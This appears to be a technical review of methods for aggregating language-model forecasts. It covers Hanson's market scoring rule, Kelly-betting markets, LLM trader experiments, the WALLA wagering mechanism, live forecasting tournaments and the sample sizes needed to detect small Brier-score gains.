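Most experiments with model traders use a market scoring rule that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. A program, the market maker, always quotes a price and accepts any trade, so nobody has to wait for a buyer or seller. One Yes share pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, which lets the price serve as a probability. If traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, the price of Yes is

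e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Raising the price from p to p′ costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)), where the operator chooses b.

Suppose b is £100, the price is 0.25, and a trader believes the probability is 0.50. To move the price to 0.50, the trader buys 110 Yes shares for £41. If the event happens, the shares pay £110, a profit of £69. If it does not, the trader loses £41.

The profit of £69 equals 100 × ln(0.50/0.25), or b times the reduction in log loss from the old price to the new one. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) therefore describes the market as a log score that traders earn in sequence. Since the log score is proper, a trader who cares only about expected profit from this trade should move the price to the probability they believe. In the example, stopping at 0.50 gives an expected profit of £14.40, while stopping at 0.40 or 0.60 gives £12.30.

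The operator pays for these profits. *LOPMM* (2026) shows that the operator's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices of the outcome that occurs, and equals b × ln(closing price/opening price). If a market opens at 50% and b is £100, the operator can lose at most £69.

This rule does not by itself average the traders' forecasts. Suppose three traders believe 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, trade once each in that order, and have enough money to move the price to their own forecast. If they ignore one another's trades, the price moves to 0.6, then 0.7, and closes at 0.9, so the first two forecasts have no effect on the closing price. For that price to combine their knowledge, the traders must either limit their bets or learn from earlier prices.

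### Kelly betting turns a market into a weighted average

Kelly betting limits each bet to the share of a trader's wealth that makes the wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the price is m and the trader believes the probability of Yes is p, the trader stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on Yes when p is above m, and (m − p)/m on No when p is below m.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market in which every trader follows the Kelly betting rule and an auctioneer finds the price at which purchases of Yes and No balance. It proves that this price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When all traders have equal wealth, the price is the simple average.

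If traders A, B and C have equal wealth and assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to Yes, the price is 2.2/3 = 0.733. A and B think this is too high and bet on No, while C bets on Yes.

| Trader | Belief | Share of own wealth staked | Share of all wealth after a Yes | Share of all wealth after a No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 18.2% on No | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| B | 0.7 | 4.5% on No | 31.8% | 37.5% |
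| C | 0.9 | 62.5% on Yes | 40.9% | 12.5% |

Each trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m after a Yes and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) after a No. This is Bayes' rule, with a trader's share of the wealth serving as the probability that the trader is the right one to follow. If the three traders repeated their forecasts on the next question, the price would be 0.755 after a Yes or 0.675 after a No.

A Kelly market therefore takes a simple average on the first question and fits weights after that. If a trader starts with a share w of the wealth, the total log loss of the market price can exceed that trader's total by at most ln(1/w). This is because the trader's share after any number of questions is w × e^(market's total log loss − trader's total log loss), and a share cannot exceed 1.

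With three traders who start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 3 = 1.10, regardless of the number of questions or their outcomes. Over 100 questions, that is an average of at most 0.011 per question, or 0.027 with 15 traders.

But the guarantee is only relative to the market's best trader. Like the AFTER method in the economic studies, a Kelly market can miss the gain from combining several good forecasters. Suppose two models are equally skilled, but their log losses on a question typically differ by 0.3. After 100 independent questions, luck alone would typically make their totals differ by about 3. The luckier model would then have e³, or about 20, times the other's wealth, and the price would be close to that model's forecast. This is the same estimation error that affects fitted weights, and it can make the market worse than the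 simple average.

Betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount slows this concentration. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes half the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies halfway between the trader's forecast and the market price. Each trader's weight becomes their wealth times their fraction, so traders can use the fraction to express confidence. If C staked half the Kelly amount in the example, the price would be 0.70.

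The researchers also simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs who bet over 150 rounds on an event with a 50% chance in each round. When the traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price depended more on recent outcomes than on old ones. This weighting could help when models' relative skill changes, but it also kept the price moving after the long-run frequency had settled.

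### Ten copies of one small model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, by Begin and colleagues, tested a market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one right and one wrong answer. In each of three rounds, the copies took turns seeing the current prices, choosing an answer and stating their confidence. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times.

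The market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

The 2.6-point gap is too small to show that the market did harm, because the market's figure has a margin of error of 5.2 points. Other runs of ten copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.60. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%. These results better support the conclusion that adding copies did not help. The study did not compare the market with a majority vote or simple average of the same ten answers, so it does not show whether the market was a worse way to combine them.

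The betting rule may have hurt the market's performance. A copy bet only if its confidence exceeded the price of its chosen answer, and it staked a share of its wealth equal to the difference. With a confidence of 0.9 and a price of 0.5, it staked 40%, whereas Kelly betting would stake 80%. At a price of 0.8, it staked 10% instead of 50%. The copies also stated a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 whether or not they were usually right, so bet size was a poor guide to answer quality. In a small preliminary test, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) improved an agent's trading results by changing only how the agent selected and sized its bets, not its forecasts.

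Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers raters preferred. They attribute much of the correlation to this training.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
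| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton comparison is the least informative because the earlier model was hardly better than guessing, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. The two Tulu comparisons are good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model err together more often.

Preference training raised the larger Tulu model's correlation but also made it 10 points more accurate, so one copy after training was probably a better choice than several before it. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes answers more random, lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, but accuracy also fell from 71.2% to 69.3%.

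Using different models made errors less correlated without relying on randomness. Among four small models from different families, errors had a correlation of 0.40 between models and 0.68 between copies of the same model. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference well within the margin of error.

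### Facts split among three traders

Markets are more useful when each trader knows something the others do not. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) set up 1,772 such markets, each with three model traders. The question was whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A had exceeded 1 million, and each fact had a 50% chance of being true. Every trader knew the rule linking the facts to the answer, but only some of the facts.

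The rule had four versions. In the first three, each trader knew one fact. In the fourth and hardest, each trader knew two facts, and each lacked a different one. The table compares the median closing price with the simple average of the forecasts that the traders should have made from their private facts alone. Both columns give the probability assigned to the true outcome.

| Version | The answer is Yes if | Correct private forecasts of Yes | Simple average | Median market price |
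|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three are true | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.83 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are true | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Hardest | Exactly two are true | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the hard version, all three facts are true, so the answer is certainly Yes. But each trader knows only one fact and gives a 25% chance that the other two are also true. Any weighted average of their forecasts is therefore 25%, as are the median and the log-odds mean. Extremizing makes the forecast worse. With a = 2, it falls to 10%.

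A market can reach the right answer if the traders reason about one another's bets. The first trader moves the price to 0.25. That trader would have moved it to 0 if their fact had been false, so the second trader can infer that the fact is true and move the price to 0.50, which is the £41 purchase in the worked example. The third trader can then infer that the first two facts are true, and should move the price close to 1. The median price was 0.73, so the models often managed at least part of this reasoning.

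Simple averaging does less badly across all eight combinations of facts than in this combination alone. If the answer is Yes only when all three facts are true, the simple average of correct private forecasts has an expected Brier score of 0.083. Ignoring the private facts and always forecasting 12.5% would score 0.109, while a forecaster who knew all three facts would score 0.

In the hardest version, all three facts are again true, so the answer is No, and each trader, seeing two true facts, forecasts 50%. If one of the facts had been false, the answer would have been Yes, but the correct private forecasts would still all have been 50%. No average or other rule that uses only these forecasts can tell the two cases apart, however many past questions a researcher uses to fit it.

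Traders can still work out the answer by noticing when others leave the price unchanged. If the third fact were false, the second trader would know it. Since the first trader had not moved the price to 0, the second would also know that the other two facts were true and would move the price to 1. When the price instead stays at 0.50, the third trader can infer that the third fact is true and that the answer is No. The models rarely managed this. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments also seldom reason more than two steps ahead.

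### Typical markets and disastrous ones

The median price of the true outcome over all 1,772 markets was 0.91. The mean Brier score was 0.266, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, because some markets closed near certainty on the wrong answer.

The simple average of correct private forecasts would have scored 0.226 over the four versions and beaten the markets' mean score in three of them. It would have scored 0.063 in the easy version, where the markets scored 0.07 at best; 0.028 in the medium version, where they scored about 0.2; and 0.25 in the hardest, where they scored up to 0.43. The markets had a clear advantage only in the hard version, where the average gives 25% to something certain. The average's scores assume that every model works out its own forecast correctly. Some of the traders were as small as Gemma 3 4B, so an average of their actual forecasts might have been worse.

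Teams that scored higher on general tests of ability had fewer markets that failed badly, although their typical market was not significantly better. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets had a mean Brier score of 0.149, clearly better than the simple average's 0.226. The table shows how many markets closed within 0.1 of the correct price.

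| Version | Four most capable teams, January 2026 | Frontier teams, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 22.2% | 16.7% |

With about 144 markets in each cell, the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. But the way markets failed did change in the hardest version. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of these markets closed within 0.1 of the wrong answer, compared with 10.4% for the April teams. Two thirds of the April markets closed near 0.5, which is what the simple average of private forecasts would have given. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the difficulty at which markets fail may already have changed.

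Letting the traders post public comments made no significant difference, even though one honest comment from each would have settled any of these markets. The traders were competing for profit, so they had a reason to keep their facts to themselves. Their private notes averaged 84 words, and their public comments averaged 40. Neither more rounds of trading nor instructions to plan ahead helped significantly.

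A user who holds all the facts can much more simply put them in one prompt. A prompt such as "Exactly two of these three statements must be true, and all three are" leaves a model with nothing to infer about anyone else. A market has to beat this baseline, which should be right almost every time with facts like these. Galanis's experiment is a good test of whether models can learn from prices, but it gives a user no reason to split up information and have traders reassemble it. A market makes more sense when the information belongs to different people or companies that will not share it directly.

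### Wagers that set the weights for each question

Luo and colleagues designed a mechanism called WALLA for this situation. Each model submits a forecast and a wager without seeing the others' answers, and the combined forecast is the average weighted by the wagers. Once the outcome is known, each model receives

wager × (own score − others' score − c × wager)

The score can be one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The others' score is the average of the other models' scores, weighted by their wagers. The constant c imposes an increasingly heavy penalty on large wagers.

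A model cannot change the others' score, so it does best in expectation by reporting its actual forecast, whatever it wagers. If it expects to outscore the others by A, its best wager is A/(2c), and if it expects to do worse, its best wager is zero. An older wagering rule without the c term encourages models to bet either nothing or as much as possible, so the resulting weights are crude.

Suppose c is 0.5 and one model has read a document that leads it to forecast 90%. Its expected score is 0.91. Three other models have not read the document and forecast 50%, which scores 0.75 whatever happens. The informed model should wager 0.16. If the others have learned to wager only 0.02 each, the combined forecast is 79%, compared with 60% for the simple average.

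These wagers come from a small network attached to each model, which reads the model's internal activity and was trained on questions with known answers. WALLA therefore also fits weights to past results, but the weights can change from one question to the next. The aggregator does not receive the private documents or the models' internal activity.

Luo and colleagues tested it on biomedical research questions from PubMedQA, using copies of Aloe, an 8-billion-parameter medical model. For each question, they gave the relevant abstract to one randomly chosen copy.

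| Method | Accuracy with 4 copies | Accuracy with 8 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Weights based on the confidence of each forecast | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| Weights based on how well each copy predicts its own prompt | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| WALLA | 87.0% | 87.1% |

With 12 copies, the simple average fell to 66.2%, close to the 63.1% that one copy scores without the abstract, because each added uninformed copy reduces the informed copy's share of the average. Fixed weights could not have solved this, however much data was used to fit them, because every copy was equally likely to receive the abstract and so would have deserved the same weight.

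WALLA beat the simple average by 15 to 20 points, the largest gain for unequal weights in any of these market and wagering experiments, but the setup was built to favor unequal weights. A single copy with the abstract scored 87.6% on its own, and WALLA came close to that score without exceeding it. A user who could see the prompts would just ask that copy. A central program with access to the prompts did almost exactly that and scored 87.5%.

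On a set of artificial forecasting questions, Luo and colleagues found that weighting models by confidence worked worse than weighting them by learned wagers. Private evidence often moved the correct forecast closer to an even split, so the informed model expressed less confidence than the uninformed ones. With four models, the combined forecast's error relative to the correct probabilities was 61.4 with confidence weights, 25.6 with a simple average and 2.2 with WALLA's learned wagers.

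### Different models without private text

WALLA has much less to gain when every model sees the same question. Luo and colleagues tested this with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Aloe, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and BioMistral). They trained the wagers on medical exam questions from MedMCQA and general knowledge questions from MMLU. They also tested the MMLU-trained wagers on science questions from ARC-Challenge.

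| Method | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Best single model | 79.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| WALLA | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Central program trained on all the models' internal activity | 82.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |

WALLA beat the simple average by 1.6 to 4.7 points but beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. The training questions would probably have been enough to identify the best model, since Gemma 2 led the next best by about 5 points on MMLU and 9 on ARC-Challenge. The simple average also included some very weak models. On MedMCQA, BioMistral scored 47.5% and Gemma 2 62.9%, while the other two scored about 79%. Averaging only the two stronger models might have closed much of the gap with WALLA, but the main comparison includes neither a selected subset of models nor an average with fixed fitted weights.

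When four models answered PubMedQA questions and one of them had the abstract, the simple average scored 76.5% and WALLA's learned wagers scored 82.1%. Weighting each model by how well it predicts its own prompt scored slightly higher, at 83.6%, and required no training. But when another model also received an unrelated abstract, the score for this weighting fell to 77.0%, while WALLA still scored 81.2%. Learned wagers are therefore more useful than prompt-based weights when a model may have received the wrong document.

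Recalibrating the individual models raised WALLA's scores on the two PubMedQA tests to 86.2% and 87.2%. It also raised the MedMCQA score to 82.5% and the MMLU score to 87.7%, but slightly lowered the ARC-Challenge score, to 89.6%. As in the studies of fitted weights, the main results do not include a simple average of the same recalibrated models, so they do not show how much of the remaining lead comes from the wagers.

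## Complete forecasting systems and live tournaments

People who forecast with language models usually use an aggregation rule as one part of a larger system, which searches the news, runs several forecasts, merges them and often recalibrates the result. Live tournaments test such systems on events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't have leaked. However, a system's score doesn't show how much each part contributed.

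### What a live test adds and what it hides

*WorldCup Arena* (2026) asks models about World Cup matches before kickoff, so they can't recall the results, though one tournament covers a narrow subject. A backtest uses events that are already over, so researchers have to hide the outcomes, which is difficult when a system can search the web. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about a company's stock, with a cutoff date of July 21, 2024, it returned the price from July 2025 because the page contained a live price display.

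Such leaks can make a weak system look strong. When Alur and colleagues tried different models in their forecasting system, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best Brier score, 0.1076. They then found that 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

Leaks can also distort comparisons between aggregation rules. Suppose nine of ten runs forecast 50%, and the tenth finds the result and forecasts 99%. The simple average is about 55%, while a supervising model that reads all ten explanations can adopt the 99% forecast. The supervisor would look much better than the average in this backtest but would have no such advantage on a live question.

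Alur and colleagues checked their main results for leaks and found little effect. Removing every response that an automated judge flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the judge missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a sample that they checked by hand, and the test didn't cover the supervisor, which runs its own searches.

We can learn little about aggregation from the total scores in their live test, because it did not compare ways of merging forecasts. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The market price scored 0.1111, which is not significantly different from the system's score with search. The effect of search was large enough to hide any ordinary difference between merging methods.

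Live tests are also slow. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores forecasts on market questions against the latest human crowd forecast until the outcome is known. Under this provisional scoring, a system gets no credit for being right when the crowd is wrong.

### Twelve models and 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, ran an early live comparison of a group of models with a human crowd. They took 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament held from October 2023 to January 2024. Within 48 hours of each question opening, they asked each of 12 models for a forecast three times and took the median of all the answers. They compared this median with the median forecast of the tournament's human participants, 925 of whom made at least one forecast.

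The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). This does not show that the two crowds were equally accurate, because the standard deviations in the study imply a margin of error of about 0.08 for the difference. The human crowd could have been better by almost 0.09 or worse by about 0.07. The models beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.05. In Karger and colleagues' later test, the gap between expert forecasters and the general public was 0.025, which a study the size of this one would probably not detect.

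Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test that they had not planned in advance. It could rule out only differences larger than 0.081, a range they acknowledge is wide. The test treated the two crowds' scores as independent samples, but some questions were harder for both crowds, so comparing them question by question could have given a more precise answer.

The median beat the models' average individual score of 0.23 but did worse than GPT-4 alone, which scored 0.15. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4 had not significantly beaten a constant 50% forecast, though a user might still have guessed that it would do best. The median also kept the models' shared bias toward "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, while only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

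In a second study on the same questions, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, saw the human median and could then revise. The alternative was to average the model's first forecast with the human median.

| Model | First forecast | Revised after seeing the human median | Simple average with the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved after seeing the human forecast, and they sensibly moved further when they had disagreed more with the crowd. But a simple average of each model's original forecast and the human forecast was slightly more accurate than the model's own update. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.011 and 0.001), but the test counted three runs on each question as separate observations, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest.

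Averaging a model with people does not always help. In the Kickstarter study, Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best human expert, and the combined forecast had a correlation of 0.67 with the true ranking, compared with 0.74 for Gemini alone.

### ForecastBench's own ensembles

Karger and colleagues included small groups of models when they launched ForecastBench, whose stored forecasts Peng and colleagues later re-analyzed. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three prompts each, all written by expert forecasters, and combined the nine forecasts in several ways. The median scored 0.197, and the geometric mean and log-odds mean both scored 0.194. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.024, so the 0.003 gap is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

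The geometric mean multiplies n probabilities and takes the nth root. It is never higher than the simple average, which can help when models lean toward "yes". But its answer depends on whether the question asks if the event will happen or if it will not. For the five forecasts in the first section, it gives a 70% chance that the event happens and a 21% chance that it does not, which implies a 79% chance that it does. The simple average and the log-odds mean give the same answer either way.

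The information in the models' prompts mattered more than the method of combining their forecasts. The top ten entries on the 1,000-question leaderboard, which also included ensembles, were all single models whose prompts contained a recent baseline value, such as the human crowd's current forecast on a market question.

### A supervisor that searches before it decides

In the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents research a question separately. The agents are usually copies of OpenAI's o3. A supervising model then reads their reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as two agents assuming different historical rates for similar events. It runs searches to settle them, writes a new forecast, and rates its confidence that the new forecast is better. If that confidence is high, the system uses the new forecast. Otherwise it keeps the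 simple average of the agents' forecasts.

The supervisor therefore starts from the simple average and is also compared against it. Qian and colleagues' method for economic forecasts can similarly fall back on the simple average.

Two simpler supervisors, which could not search and had no such fallback, did worse than the simple average. One, mentioned in the first section, could give any forecast. The other had to pick the best of the ten forecasts and did even worse, scoring 0.1191. Alur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models tended to give outlying opinions too much weight.

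The supervisor that ran searches did slightly better than the simple average. On 3.8% of questions, its forecast was better than all ten original forecasts. A simple average can never do this because it always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The supervisor must have added information in those cases, probably from its searches.

But its lead over the simple average is only 0.0015, and small changes in the setup might produce differences of the same size. The system without a supervisor or recalibration scored 0.1140 in one of Alur and colleagues' comparisons and 0.1159 in their check for leaks, although the two setups may not have been identical. The test set's 498 forecasts also cover only 200 questions, many of them asked for several dates.

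### How much came from recalibration

The system's last step is Platt scaling with a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0, which turns an average of 70%, for example, into 81%. Alur and colleagues took the value of a from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the test questions.

This one-line formula improved the score more than the supervisor did. The table compares it with other changes to the system.

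| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using o3 instead of GPT-4o (market questions) | 0.1485 | 0.1242 | 0.0243 |
| Adding search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
| Averaging ten runs instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Adding the searching supervisor | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Recalibrating | 0.1125 or 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0049 or 0.0064 |

The first row comes from a different set of questions, taken from 322 prediction markets, so its gain is only a rough guide to how much the choice of model matters.

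The last row has two possible starting points because Alur and colleagues give 0.1076 both as the score of the recalibrated simple average and as the score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor. If both descriptions are right, the supervisor did not improve on the recalibrated average. If the figure belongs only to the complete system, the score of a recalibrated simple average is unknown. The studies of fitted weights also lacked this baseline.

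Fitting the recalibration brought little further improvement. The score was 0.1104 when Alur and colleagues fitted it on a different benchmark, which preserved slightly more than half of the gain. The score was 0.1071 when they fitted it on all the test forecasts except the one being scored. Murphy warns that this second method may give overly optimistic results, because the fitting data can still include forecasts on the same question for other dates.

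Extremizing worked here because Alur and colleagues' agents, which could search the news and reason at length, tended to be too cautious. It would have hurt accuracy on Douven's questions, where the models were overconfident. A user therefore can't assume that every average of model forecasts needs adjusting in the same direction.

Alur and colleagues also combined their system with market prices, using fitted weights that sum to one. On the 322 markets, each tested on five dates, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A combination with 33% weight on the system and 67% on the market price scored 0.106. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies that an equal average would have scored about 0.107, so most of the improvement over the market price came from combining the two, not from the unequal weights. On a smaller set of 76 market questions, the fitted combination scored 0.079,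 worse than the system alone at 0.075.

### Combining evidence instead of forecasts

In most systems, a model reads all the evidence together, as Alur and colleagues' simpler supervisors do with all ten forecasts. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model judge one piece of evidence at a time. The model first estimates a prior, the probability before seeing any evidence, unless historical data can supply one. It then judges, in separate calls, how strongly each item supports or opposes each possible answer. A fixed formula based on Bayes' rule combines these judgments with the prior.

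Suppose the prior is 50% and the model rates one news report as strong support for "yes". LEAP treats such a report as 5.7 times more likely to appear if the answer is yes, which raises the probability to 85%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises it to 97%, whereas averaging two 85% forecasts gives 85%. If both reports repeat the same press release, the probability should stay at 85%. LEAP therefore prompts the model to name the source of each item and keeps only one item from each source.

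Chen and colleagues compared this with other methods on 60 tasks, giving every method the same evidence. Their Brier score averages over the answer options, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One reading of all the evidence | 0.269 |
| Average of two readings, with the same prior as LEAP | 0.250 |
| Linear opinion pool (an average of probabilities) | 0.239 |
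| LEAP without grouping items by source | 0.230 |
| LEAP | 0.206 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 |

The average of two readings used about as much text as LEAP, so extra computation does not explain LEAP's lead. Better calibration probably doesn't explain most of it either, because the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 11 percentage points for the linear pool and 9 for LEAP.

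Still, the comparison is small, and its choice of model favors LEAP. It used GPT-5.4-mini, one of the two models that LEAP helped most in the main experiment, where the Brier score improved for three of five models and got slightly worse for the other two. Fewer than half of the 347 tasks in the full set were forecasts, all on past questions rather than live ones, and the rest were research puzzles with fixed answers. LEAP also addresses a different problem from averaging several models, since a user who ran it with three models would still have to merge their answers.

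### Bots and professionals in 2026

Metaculus runs a series of live tournaments called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers.

Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, so the questions used to select the team were not used to score it. The team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts for yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions for numerical questions. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

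The professionals were slightly more accurate than the bot team, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bot team's average comparison score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the true outcome to the professionals' probability. Zero means equal accuracy, and −1 means that the bot team's log loss was 0.01 higher than the professionals'.

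Combining the bots seems to have helped. The bot that ranked first on the other questions scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of more than ten did worse, and performance leveled off at around 50 bots. This differs from the human results that Karger and colleagues cite, in which the combined forecast of all participants beat that of the best 5 to 30. One likely reason is that the lower-ranked bots were much weaker. But 99 questions are too few to say whether four bots are better than ten.

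The individual scores also suggest that combining forecasts helped the bots more than the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, yet the two teams scored almost the same. The professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so their individual forecasts may already have included much of what the group knew.

These results provide little evidence about which aggregation rule is best. Metaculus did not compare the median with a simple average or fitted weights, and many of the bots had already combined several forecasts before submitting one.

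### Better models and better pipelines

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals. The improvement to −1.25 is nearly six times the difference between the best bot alone and the ten-bot team in 2026. Metaculus used the same selection and combination rules in both tournaments, so the improvement must have come from differences in the bots, the questions or the professionals.

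Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own with nearly identical designs, which makes it easier to see the effect of the model. Most searched for news, gave a model a prompt of about 30 lines, collected five forecasts and merged them. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. More reasoning helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

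Simple bots of this kind used to rank at or near the top. One using o1 won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and one using o3 finished second out of 96 the next quarter. In spring 2026, the best simple bot finished 18th out of 173, the first time that none reached the top ten. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because that bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-ranked outside entrants who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

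In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best custom bots beat a simple bot with the same underlying model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Some of that lead is luck, since these five were the most successful of many custom bots. The lead also can't be credited to aggregation, because the bots usually divided their model calls among research, forecasting, criticism and merging. Prizewinners used about 28 calls per question and other entrants about 7. To isolate the effect of merging, a tournament would have to store each bot's separate forecasts and score their simple average alongside the bot's final answer.

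## How large a test must be, and what the extra steps cost

Even a tournament that stored every separate forecast would need thousands of questions to measure the small gains that most aggregation methods offer. Companies now replace their models before that many questions resolve. Some methods also cost several times as much per question as the simple average, and the same money could buy more searches or a better model.

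### The number of questions

When two methods answer the same questions, a researcher can subtract one method's Brier score from the other's on each question and test whether the average difference is zero. Pairing the scores in this way removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions that such a test needs. In its simplest form, it is

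n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² ≈ 7.85 × s²/d²

Here d is the average gain that the test should detect, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size d. If s is 0.1 and d is 0.005, the test needs about 3,140 questions.

A researcher can estimate s before any question resolves. If two forecasts differ by g and their midpoint misses the outcome by e, their squared errors differ by 2ge. So s, the standard deviation of that difference, is roughly twice the typical gap between the forecasts times the square root of the midpoint's Brier score. With a Brier score of 0.15, an s of 0.1 means the two methods typically differ by 13 percentage points.

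| Average gain in Brier score | Questions if s = 0.05 | Questions if s = 0.1 | Questions if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 8,700 | 35,000 | 140,000 |
| 0.005 | 785 | 3,140 | 12,600 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 200 | 785 |

The top row is the lead that the AIA Forecaster's searching supervisor had over the simple average.

For yes-or-no verdicts, s² is roughly the share of items on which two methods disagree. If weighting the judges changes 2% of verdicts and raises accuracy by half a percentage point, detecting the gain takes about 6,300 items. Miller's suggested minimum of 1,000 questions for new tests is for detecting a difference of 3 percentage points.

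Randomness in the models' answers also increases s. Researchers can reduce this effect by running each method several times per question and averaging the scores. (Averaging the forecasts would create a new aggregate.) In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to comparisons between models than the choice of questions does. But more runs can't remove the luck in whether each forecast event happens.

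### Several questions about one event

The formula assumes independent questions. If each event has m questions and the score differences within an event have a correlation of r, a test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, that is three times as many, or 9,420 instead of 3,140. The same correction is used to calculate the effective number of independent models in a correlated group.

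The correction can be large. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignores the grouping of questions by passage. This made the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for grouping by resampling whole groups of questions instead of single ones.

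Peng and colleagues resampled the linked parts of ForecastBench questions as if they were independent, so their margins of error, mostly around 0.01, are probably too narrow. Their data contain 22,162 yes-or-no parts from only 8,556 questions. Separate questions can also be linked, since one fall in the stock market affects many finance forecasts made on the same day.

### Why tests rarely favor fitted weights

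Fitted and equal weights are especially hard to tell apart because both average the same forecasts. Moving a weight toward its optimum improves the expected score by an amount that depends on the square of the distance moved, while s grows in proportion to the distance itself. Small changes in weights therefore produce gains that are tiny compared with the noise.

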